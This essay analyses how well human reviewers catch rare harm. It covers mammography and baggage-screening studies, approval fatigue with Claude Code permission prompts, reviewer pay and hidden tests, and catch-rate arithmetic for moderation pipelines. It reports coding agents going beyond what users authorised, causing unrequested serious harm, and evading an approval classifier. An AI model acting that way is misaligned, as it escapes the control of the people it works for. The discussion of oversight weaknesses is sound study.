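Professionals also miss rare problems. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers in their work only to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to someone expecting cancer.

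Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings also differed in other ways, and the radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the experiment, which fits a stricter threshold in the clinic but could be chance. Combined with the hit rates, these give a d' of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the experiment. The radiologists may therefore have been worse at telling cancers from normal cases in the clinic, as well as stricter, though 50 cancers are too few to be sure.

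Airport screeners show a similar pattern. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which screeners examined five sets of X-rayed bags. Weapons were rare in every set but the fourth. The screeners detected them better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

Both how often each kind of target appears and how often targets appear overall seem to matter. Players of the game Airport Scanner spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A filter that raises the harmful share of the queue to a quarter may therefore help reviewers catch common threats but do little to help them catch a kind of attack they see once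 a year.

The effect doesn't always appear. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones. The researchers suggest their task may have been too easy.

### Trusting the machine's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A closely related problem, complacency, is watching a machine less carefully because it has seldom been wrong. A reviewer can act on a mistaken flag, or overlook harm because the machine didn't flag it.

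When reviewers work through a queue of flagged conversations, the rarity of real problems can make them more likely to dismiss a case, while automation bias, their trust in the machine's flag, can make them more likely to act on it. But if a second model has summarised the conversation as probably fiction, both effects make dismissal more likely.

Mammography provides examples of both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined people who read scans after an AI system had read them. These second readers missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 32 of the 45, the AI had missed it too, which may have reassured them, although some of these cancers may have been hard to see. In the other 13, the AI had correctly marked the cancer and the person dismissed the mark.

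How much checking a machine deserves depends on how often it is wrong, and a reviewer who misjudges this can lose a lot of time. *Counting the Bandages* works through an example of checking AI-written drafts. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, but wastes ten hours if it gets through. Finding an error then saves 590 minutes, so it is worth looking until the chance of a remaining error falls to 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, this takes about 12 minutes per draft.

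A reviewer who believes only 1% of drafts contain an error will stop after less than a minute. This saves 11.5 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors, for an average net loss of about 34 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes, so reviewers who have to guess the rate should guess high.

The same work includes an experiment in which the reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. When told the drafter's true error rate, the model let no wrong figures through. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs. The model was given explicit costs to work from, which people seldom have, so the experiment is not direct evidence about human reviewers.

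People can also trust output that they are supposed to check. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, surveyed 63 people who had spent about 15 minutes with an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature. The tool makes users approve its work at several checkpoints, yet 35% of participants reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. The survey relied on self-reported trust and did not test whether participants missed errors.

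### Approving an agent's commands

Developers who use coding agents such as Claude Code may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day. Their work is similar to that of hidden reviewers, and anyone who relies on the result may assume that the developers did it carefully.

In its February risk report, Anthropic wrote that its own employees' review of commands "appears to be weak" even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It suggested that employees become less cautious because they rarely find anything malicious when they check. Most employees also let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking.

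Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because a careful user would also approve nearly all commands if nearly all were harmless. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission prompts, but they may also reject a harmless plan because they want something else.

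Better evidence comes from an experiment for which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic's classifier, which can approve or block commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the 116 that the classifier allowed, the testers rejected six.

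Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Both fatigue and a long run of harmless prompts could explain the decline.

A stricter threshold alone is unlikely to explain such a low catch rate. If the testers had a d' of 2.56, like the reviewer in the earlier example, a 13.6% catch rate would mean that they rejected only about one harmless command in 8,000, whereas Claude Code's ordinary users reject 3% of prompts. Testers may behave differently from ordinary users, but it seems more likely that many testers didn't read the prompt. If people who read a prompt catch 90% of dangerous commands, about one tester in seven read it.

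The study is limited because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers had no code of their own to protect. A developer working on a company's live database might be more careful. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the classifier. But users choose which mode to work in, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

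Anthropic responded by asking people for approval less often. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the classifier by default. When the classifier blocks a command, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Using the classifier should reduce the number of prompts people see and increase the share that deserve attention.

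This makes the classifier's misses more important. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic called the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

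### Remedies and their costs

Seeded items, which are test cases with known answers hidden in the queue, can make rare targets seem more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and showed the answer after each of these, students found more of the Ts in the original 250 without raising more false alarms.

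The extra displays added a fifth to the workload, and each came with three seconds of feedback. Students also took about 8% (0.23 seconds) longer to decide that a real display contained no T. The extra displays raised the share of all displays with a T to 25%. If only 1% of the real displays had contained one, reaching 25% would have taken 80 extra displays and added almost a third to the workload.

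Seeds also have to resemble the real targets. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved mainly on the letter that appeared more often among the seeds. Seeding an agent-review queue with deleted folders might therefore do little to help reviewers notice stolen data.

Evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but they also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeded cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the same scans. Adding a second reader roughly doubles the labour, and Becker and colleagues note conflicting evidence on whether it reduces the rarity effect.

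Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Asking them to pick the most target-like item in each image eliminated it, because they no longer had to decide whether a target was present. But the effect returned when a second step required them to decide whether the item they had picked was really a target. A company could still use the first step to rank an agent's commands by how suspicious they look, as long as somebody then examines the top of the list properly.

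Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This is difficult when they see only flagged conversations, because a conversation's presence in the queue reveals the verdict. A company could hide the verdict by mixing in conversations that the filter had passed, but this would make harmful cases rarer in the queue. In the earlier example, 16 of 65 flagged conversations were harmful. Adding 65 randomly chosen conversations that the filter had passed would double the reviewer's work and cut the harmful share from about 25% to 13%, which could lead to more misses.

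Companies can also design prompts that force reviewers to think before they accept a machine's answer. Islam and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and others in which such prompts reduced over-reliance on AI, but people liked them less than easier interfaces. Unlike hidden reviewers, developers can often switch off a prompt that annoys them, and about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

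## What reviewers are paid and measured for

Companies pay reviewers for things that are easy to count, such as hours worked or cases closed. Careful judgement is harder to measure, so a company usually has to infer it by comparing some of a reviewer's answers with answers it trusts. This gives reviewers who want to keep their jobs a reason to try to match the trusted answers.

Hourly pay varies widely. In 2023, some contractors checking answers from Google's Bard earned $14, according to Popular Science. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports $16 to $21 for raters hired by the contractor GlobalLogic to work on Google's AI. Some OpenAI assignments reportedly pay over $50, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers, found a median of $15. AWU-CWA, a union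 at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, recruited through social media and worker networks, so the respondents may be unhappier than most.

### What each scheme rewards

Pay per task rewards speed. If a task pays $1, a reviewer who spends four minutes on it earns $15 an hour, and one who spends two minutes earns $30. Reviewers who can choose their own tasks also have a reason to skip the hard ones.

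Hourly pay removes that reward, so companies often add a time target. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker, John, who earned a reduced rate for any time beyond what the company expected, which took him below the national minimum wage. On these terms, checking one more fact after the expected time lowers a worker's average hourly pay. In the union survey, more than half of the workers with a time allowance said it was often too short for accurate work.

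A company can also score reviewers by how often they agree with each other, which can reward them for giving an answer they think is wrong. Suppose a reviewer has connected the man's question about the rifle with his earlier one about the car park, and wants to escalate the case. The reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that a colleague judging the same conversation will read only the flagged message and dismiss the case. If the company pays a 10-cent bonus for agreement, the reviewer can expect to earn an average of 8 cents by dismissing the case and 2 cents by escalating it.

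Agreement among reviewers is a useful measure when most of them are right, because a reviewer who clicks at random will disagree with colleagues much more often than a careful one. It works badly when only a few reviewers notice a problem. Comparing reviewers with an auditor has the same weakness if the auditor misses the same problems, and reviewers can learn an auditor's habits.

Reviewers who can be dismissed for low scores become cautious about giving unusual answers. Those close to the dismissal threshold will tend to choose whatever is easiest to defend, such as the software's own verdict. Many reviewers also don't know what to aim for. In the union survey, 86% said the measures for staying in good standing were somewhat or very unclear.

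### When careful work pays

For a reviewer who cares only about money, careful work pays if

(audit rate) × (chance that careless work is wrong) × (penalty) ≥ (cost of care)

The audit rate is the share of items that the company rechecks. The penalty is what the reviewer loses when an audit finds a mistake, such as a bonus or the job. The cost of care is the value of the extra time and effort it takes to review one item carefully.

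Suppose reviewing an item carefully takes two minutes, worth $0.50 at the survey's median wage, and the company audits 2% of items. A careless reviewer approves everything unread. In the third row, the company replaces the audits with harmful cases planted among the items, which the careless reviewer always gets wrong.

| | Chance that an item exposes the reviewer | Average number of items before this happens | Penalty needed |
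|---|---|---|---|
| Careless approval is wrong in 5% of items | 0.1% | 1,000 | $500 |
| Careless approval is wrong in 0.1% of items | 0.002% | 50,000 | $25,000 |
| 5% of items are seeded harmful cases | 5% | 20 | $10 |

In the first row, the careless reviewer gets through 1,000 items on average before an audit finds a mistake. By then the reviewer has saved $500 worth of effort, so carelessness is still profitable if the penalty is less than $500.

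A $500 penalty is realistic, since it is a little more than a week's pay for the median worker in the survey, but $25,000 is more than that worker earns in a year. When harm is this rare, even firing reviewers for their first mistake may not give them enough reason to be careful. Seeded items solve this problem because the company decides how often they appear.

A more precise filter also lowers the penalty needed. If a quarter of the queue is harmful, as in the earlier example, a reviewer who dismisses everything is wrong a quarter of the time, so a penalty of about $100 is enough.

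The condition assumes that careful reviewers never fail an audit. If they are wrong on 1% of items and careless reviewers on 5%, the incentive to be careful comes only from the four-point difference, so the penalty has to rise from $500 to $625. A careful reviewer would then lose an average of 12.5 cents an item to penalties, and the company would have to pay more or risk losing its best reviewers.

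Reviewers can be motivated by concern for users as well as by money. One of Google's raters, under pressure to work faster on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, told the Guardian that she pictured someone who had just been diagnosed searching for the information she was editing. In a reply quoted by Futurism, Google said that raters' feedback helps measure its systems but does "not directly impact" its algorithms or models.

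### Choosing the test items

Reviewers can respond to hidden tests by working just hard enough to pass. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) modelled a company that gives the people who label its training data a base wage, plus a bonus for passing a hidden test. With more test items, the company can measure effort more accurately, but the labellers can also reduce their effort to just above the pass mark with little risk of losing the bonus.

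Because annotators adjust their effort, extra test items help less than ordinary statistics would suggest. If effort were fixed, the randomness in who gets the bonus would shrink exponentially as the number of items, n, increased. When annotators adjust their effort, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 test items to 100 would reduce it by a factor of about 2.4.

Liu and colleagues conclude that test items should have clear answers and look like ordinary items. Clear answers matter because people reasonably disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better. Suppose raters must match the answer key on at least 8 of 10 comparisons to pass. A rater who chooses at random passes about 5% of the time, and a careful rater who agrees with the key on 95% of items passes 99% of the time. But if the items are so debatable that careful raters agree with the key only 70%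 of the time, just 38% of them pass.

In an experiment with 90 people, Liu and colleagues compared realistic test items with obvious ones that told people which option to select. People who got every realistic item right were more accurate on the ordinary items than those who got one wrong. The obvious items separated people by accuracy less well. Realistic tests therefore seem better at identifying careful workers, although the experiment does not show that they make anyone more careful.

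Tests with clear answers mostly check easy cases, so a reviewer could pass them all and still rush the difficult conversations. If reviewers recognise half of the seeded items in the table's third row, the penalty needed doubles to $20, and if they recognise all of them, no penalty is large enough.

### Reviewers who use AI

Several contractors who were supposed to give human feedback on OpenAI's models were fired for using AI to do it, as Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). According to an internal document, some of OpenAI's projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor said that people use AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught.

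Some contractors check other contractors' work for signs of AI, such as repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. Their instructions forbid them to use AI, including Grammarly, and also ban AI-detection tools as unreliable. Reviewers may not tell workers why they suspect them, because that would make AI use easier to hide. This is a sensible precaution against cheating, but it is hard on honest workers, who can't find out what made them look suspicious.

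Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to train AI. Mercor replied that it hires experts for their judgement, that its contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects, and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse. It said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

Suppose the checkers spot 80% of AI-written work and wrongly suspect 5% of honest work. Their suspicions would be correct 94% of the time if half of all work were AI-written, but only 14% of the time if 1% were. Cox's anonymous sources can't say how common AI use is, but researchers have tried to measure it on platforms where people do small online tasks.

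Early estimates of AI use by crowd workers were high. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 for each summary of a medical abstract, and estimated that the workers had used AI for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The sample was small, and chatbots summarise well. A follow-up that July, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about a third of summaries on another platform, Prolific, were AI-written.

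Rates of suspected AI use can differ greatly between platforms. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. Based on signs such as pasted text, they suspected AI use by under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. All the participants had approval rates above 98% for their past work, so a high approval rate on Mechanical Turk was little help in predicting whether someone would use AI. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* found a similar rate on Prolific in 2025, where about 9% of 928 participants submitted answers that they apparently had not typed themselves, despite measures to deter this.

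The most extensive measurement gives a much lower figure. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions from the same workers. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it at least once. The 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

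The 1% figure could be too low, because the workers chose to donate their histories and many also used other chatbots. The figure covers a wide range of studies, including quick multiple-choice questions that are probably faster to answer without a chatbot. OpenAI's contractors write critiques of replies, which is more like summarising, so I would not expect their rate to be as low.

Workers had almost no financial reason to avoid AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that Sehgal and colleagues could confirm had broken an explicit ban. With almost no penalty, the condition for careful work predicts far more AI use than they found. Many workers may be honest, or find a chatbot not worth the trouble. Because a few workers account for most of the AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging workers on their record across many studies as well as checking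 individual answers.

Hidden tests may not catch AI use. Prolific tells researchers that AI passes around 99.8% of standard attention checks. In the keystroke study, participants who apparently got help outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, which would put their average above about 93% of honest participants. If a reviewer hands the work to an AI that fails only 2% of seeded items, the penalty needed in the table's third row rises from $10 to $500.

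An AI-written verdict may well be right, but the company is paying for a second opinion and isn't getting one. This can happen even when reviewers use AI openly. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators largely adopted an AI's suggested labels, which changed the overall mix of labels and made AI models look more accurate when tested against those labels.

### Deliberate bad rating

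A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose to sabotage the training. The contractor wasn't sure it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

Choosing at random saves a rater effort, so the right penalty could deter it. But a rater has to read the answers properly to pick the worst one, so someone who does this isn't trying to save time, and penalizing carelessness won't remove the motive.

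Test items with an obvious best answer would quickly expose a rater who always picks the worst one. A cleverer saboteur would get those items right and choose badly only when the answers were close, where honest raters also disagree. One anonymous account shows that sabotage happens, but not how often.

### Insecurity and silence

Insecure work can weaken the threat of dismissal, because people who expect their job to end soon have less to lose by being careless. *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Mercor ended a project with thousands of contractors and then offered them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21.

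But losing even a bad job can be a disaster. A quarter of the workers in the union survey relied on public assistance. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals and people who do this work alongside full-time jobs. Dismissal would be a much larger penalty for the first group.

Workers can also lose income without knowing why. In the survey, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay while suspended. One former worker on the training platform Outlier described going three months without work, with no formal way to appeal, until a manager stepped in. The worker suspected that an automated flag had caused the suspension. Penalties that seem arbitrary don't encourage careful work, because careful workers expect to be penalized too.

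These conditions also discourage reviewers from raising concerns. OpenAI's Project Lily contractors are supposed to escalate possible safety problems, but if writing up a concern takes ten unpaid minutes, a contractor who could otherwise earn $15 an hour loses $2.50. Escalating is also an unusual answer, so it would lower a reviewer's agreement score. There is little direct evidence on how often reviewers stay silent for these reasons.

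Secrecy agreements make it harder to complain outside the company. AWU-CWA and TechEquity call for workers to be able to organise without fear of violating these agreements, and Cox's contractors spoke anonymously because they weren't allowed to talk to the press. Still, in May 2023 a contract worker for Appen, another of Google's suppliers, wrote to the US Congress that the pace of work would make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous", according to a report quoted on Slashdot. In April 2025 GlobalLogic workers published a letter demanding fairer pay and job security (The Nation, 2025).

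### Better pay, expertise and feedback

It is still unclear whether higher pay makes reviewers more careful. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI use was more common in better-paid studies, perhaps because their tasks tended to be harder. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a trial registered by Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), should provide better evidence. It randomly varies base pay, bonuses and penalties for about 3,000 people, whose tasks include labelling data. It is due to end on December 31, 2026, and has not reported results.

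Paying more for better-chosen people can save money. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers cost $41 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the real cost to $93. Local students cost $69. They were also right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

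According to OSnews, Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Google's contractors had to assess answers about medication doses and state laws without specific expertise. In the union survey, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

Hiring experts doesn't guarantee that they will share what they know. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which US workers contributed less of their expertise when they learned that their data could train AI to replace them. Reviewers have reason to worry about being replaced too. According to Slashdot, documents seen by Wired suggested that GlobalLogic was using human raters to train a system that could rate answers automatically.

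Rules against AI can also make the work worse. In a second experiment with 720 people, Veselovsky and colleagues directly asked some workers not to use AI and showed them the text as an image so they couldn't copy it. Estimated AI use fell from 28% to 16%. But among summaries that seemed human-written, those by workers who had been directly asked not to use AI kept less of the essential information. Xu and Malkin found that blocking copy and paste lowered data quality on Mechanical Turk, though a simple request not to use AI apparently eliminated AI use on Prolific.

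Feedback looks more promising, and it may partly explain why seeded displays helped the students in Becker and colleagues' letter-search experiment, although the extra practice with targets may have helped as much. Many data workers get no feedback, and one said in the union survey that it was impossible to improve without knowing why the company had rejected a task. Explaining a failed test item shows the reviewer what test items look like, so a company that gives feedback needs a steady supply of new ones.

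## How much protection a human check adds to an automated filter

Even a careful reviewer can only catch harm in the conversations they read. How much harm a company stops therefore depends heavily on whether its reviewers read every conversation or only those the filter flags.

### Reading the flags or reading everything

If people see only flagged conversations, three things have to happen before anyone acts on a harmful one. The filter has to flag it, a reviewer has to open it, and the reviewer has to recognise the harm. The pipeline's catch rate is the product of the three:

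pipeline catch rate = (filter catch rate) × (share of flags read) × (reviewer catch rate)

With a 90% filter, an 80% reviewer and enough staff to read every flag, the system catches 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 72% of harmful conversations. That is lower than the filter's own 90%, because reviewers wrongly dismiss some that the filter flagged. Reviewers help by dismissing most of the false alarms, such as the thriller writers. Even perfect reviewers couldn't raise the catch rate above 90%, because nobody reads the conversations the filter passes.

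A company could instead have people check every conversation without seeing the filter's verdict, and act if either the person or the filter finds harm. Harm then gets through only if both miss it:

pipeline catch rate = 1 − (1 − filter catch rate) × (1 − reviewer catch rate)

With the same filter and reviewer, this is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 98%. The table also includes false alarms, assuming that the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations and that a reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of the harmless ones they read.

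| | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 90% | 1% |
| People read every flag | 72% | 0.05% |
| People check everything independently | 98% | 6% |

Checking everything catches the most harm but leads to about 120 times as many wrongful bans or reports as reading the flags does.

### One day of flags

A service might have 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. The same filter flags 90 of the harmful ones and 9,999 of the harmless ones, or about 10,090 in total. Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. At two minutes each, reading all the flagged conversations takes 336 hours, a day's work for 42 people.

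A company with eight or nine reviewers can read about a fifth of the flags. If it picks which ones to read at random, it catches about 14 of the 100 harmful conversations.

| What happens to the harmful conversations | Number |
|---|---|
| The filter doesn't flag them | 10 |
| The filter flags them but nobody reads them | 72 |
| A reviewer reads and dismisses them | 3.6 |
| A reviewer catches them | 14.4 |

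Better training would do little for this company, since even perfect reviewers would raise the number caught only from 14 to 18. A filter that missed nothing but produced just as many false alarms would raise it to 16, while reading every flag would raise it to 72. The estimate of 14 may itself be too high, because people tend to miss more when harm is this rare in their queue.

Checking all one million conversations would take more than 4,000 reviewers. The filter passes only about one harmful conversation for every 99,000 harmless ones, so finding a harmful conversation it missed would take roughly 4,100 hours of reading, compared with less than five hours to find one among the flagged conversations. This is probably why companies read only the flagged ones.

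Ranking the flagged conversations can help without extra staff. Suppose the software sorts them by how likely they are to be harmful, and the top fifth contains 70% of the 90 harmful ones. Reviewers who read only that fifth see 63 harmful conversations and catch about 50.

Ranking by severity can be worthwhile even if it doesn't raise the total number caught. If 10 of the 90 correctly flagged conversations are threats to kill somebody, reviewers who read a random fifth will catch 1.6 of them on average. If a ranking places all ten near the top, reviewers will catch eight.

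But when flags are ranked, reviewers will almost never see some kinds of harm. The man who asked about the car park and the rifle would probably rank low, because none of his messages was very alarming. If the filter flagged five such conversations on different days, reviewers reading at random would have a 58% chance of catching at least one, while reviewers using a ranking that always placed them near the bottom would catch none. A company can limit this risk by having reviewers spend some of their time on randomly chosen flags.

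Reading only the top-ranked conversations has the same effect as using a stricter filter. In this example, the software flags 90% of harmful conversations but only 63% reach a person, so a company that published the 90% figure would mislead readers. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents relied on such selection far more heavily in February 2026, when a researcher read about one full transcript for every 500 flags.

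### Shared blind spots

The 98% figure assumes that the filter and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes. If two human reviewers each miss 20% of harmful conversations, the share that both miss is 4% (0.2 × 0.2) only if their misses are unrelated.

In practice, some conversations are harder to judge than others. Suppose that both reviewers catch every harmful case in the easier two-thirds, and each misses 60% of the remaining third. Each misses 20% overall, but together they miss ⅓ × 0.6 × 0.6, or 12%. That is three times the 4% they would miss if their errors were independent, even though they never discussed a case. A third reviewer like them would reduce the joint miss rate to 7.2%, compared with 0.8% if all three were independent.

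Statisticians describe this with a correlation, here 0.5, which measures how strongly the two reviewers' misses go together:

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The two reviewers' miss rates are m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation. In the example, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12.

Software engineers worked on the same problem decades ago, when they hoped that several versions of a program would rarely fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes how Eckhardt and Lee showed that even separately developed versions tend to fail together, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson then tested 27 independently written programs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

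Ghanem argues that AI checkers could make the problem worse, because two formally separate companies can still license the same model, with the same blind spots. His broader claim, that models from one family will fail together when they write, defend and test software, is still a hypothesis.

A filter and a reviewer can also miss the same kinds of harmful conversations. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, they both miss 8% of harmful conversations instead of 2%. Having people read all million conversations would then raise the catch rate from the filter's 90% to only 92%.

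With that correlation, the reviewer would catch 87% of the harmful conversations the filter flagged but only 20% of those it missed. A company that tested reviewers on their ordinary queue would see the 87% rate and could easily assume they would do as well on other conversations.

The second check can be a conventional code analyser or a mathematical proof instead of a person. Ghanem points out that these do not share a language model's blind spots, at least for the kinds of fault they cover. He also warns that a person who sees the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

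### How much credit chemical plants give a person

Chemical engineers routinely estimate how often human checks fail. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), they multiply the expected frequency of a fault by the probability that each independent safeguard fails when needed. Suppose a plant's cooling fails once every 10 years, operators fail to respond correctly to the alarm one time in 10, and a relief valve fails one time in 100. The estimated accident rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 per year, or once in 10,000 years.

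One in 10 is the usual figure for operators. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's workplace-safety regulator, gives it as typical of a well-designed system, and says that one in 100 may be achievable with exceptional care. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, are stricter. Bridges and Dowell helped to invent LOPA, and they allow one in 10 at best and no credit at all for anything worse. (An IPL is an independent protection layer, the method's name for a safeguard that counts.)

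Even this much credit comes with conditions. Bridges and colleagues accept the figure on expert judgement alone only if all of these hold:

- The operator has at least 15 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and act.
- The operator has explicit criteria and instructions for responding.
- The response doesn't depend on several people.
- The operator can tell whether the response is working.

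Otherwise the company has to justify the figure with a more detailed calculation or with tests. An operator whose own mistake caused the problem doesn't count as a safeguard against it. A response that requires diagnosing a novel fault gets no credit in LOPA, however much time the operator has. HSE also expects companies to verify operators' workload and prevent floods of alarms.

Bridges and colleagues prefer to test the response directly. At three companies, supervisors and other staff handed operators a card describing an alarm and timed what they did. The operators responded correctly and in time in all 98 drills, which suggests a failure rate of no more than about 3%. But the operators learned of the alarm from the card, so the drills could not measure how often they would fail to notice one. Bridges and colleagues add in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (2026) that most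 companies have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms.

Under these rules, a reviewer who misses 20% of harmful conversations would get no credit. In the worked example, where people read a random fifth of the flags, the human step fails to catch 84% of the harmful conversations the filter flagged. Deciding whether a stranger's violent story is fiction also seems more like diagnosing an unfamiliar fault than following a procedure.

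The comparison is loose, because LOPA's figures are rounded allowances for operators with prepared responses to known alarms. A check that catches 80% of harm is still useful, but a company should be cautious about counting on it to stop harm when other checks fail.

LOPA also counts everything that a safeguard needs to work. Bridges and colleagues report that several companies found their relief valves failed 0.1% to 2% of the time. The companies also found that workers had left a nearby valve closed about 1% to 4% of the time, which can make the relief valve useless. Likewise, a reviewer's verdict has no effect until other people receive it and act on it.

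### After the verdict

On October 20, 2025, police drew their guns on a student holding a bag of Doritos at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert, an AI system that scans the school's camera footage for weapons, had flagged a possible gun.

The reviewers had identified the mistake before the principal reported the alert to police. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), Omnilert sent the alert at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

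The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that the state's inspector general for education found the principal had missed the cancellation. The principal had opened a link in the alert's text message and enlarged the image, and the investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the later text cancelling the alert. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department.

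The school system says it notifies staff outside its safety office only for their awareness. But a principal who sees what looks like a gun, and no cancellation, has a good reason to call for help. Omnilert had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required the police. If reviewers cancel 3,000 alerts and somebody acts on one in every 1,000 of those, there will be about three mistaken calls.

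The school system could wait for the reviewers to confirm an alert before sending it to anyone else. That would have prevented this call, but it would delay alerts about a real gun by a minute or two. The inspector general made milder recommendations, that the safety office review how many people receive alerts and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

The response can also fail after a reviewer confirms real harm. The catch rate therefore includes a fourth factor, the share of confirmed cases in which somebody acts effectively and in time. If that share is 90%, the catch rate of the 72% pipeline falls to about 65%.

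AI agents can also detect a problem without fixing it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. An agent or tool had flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response in those runs removed the underlying error. The sample excluded any runs that a good response had saved, so it does not measure how often responses work.

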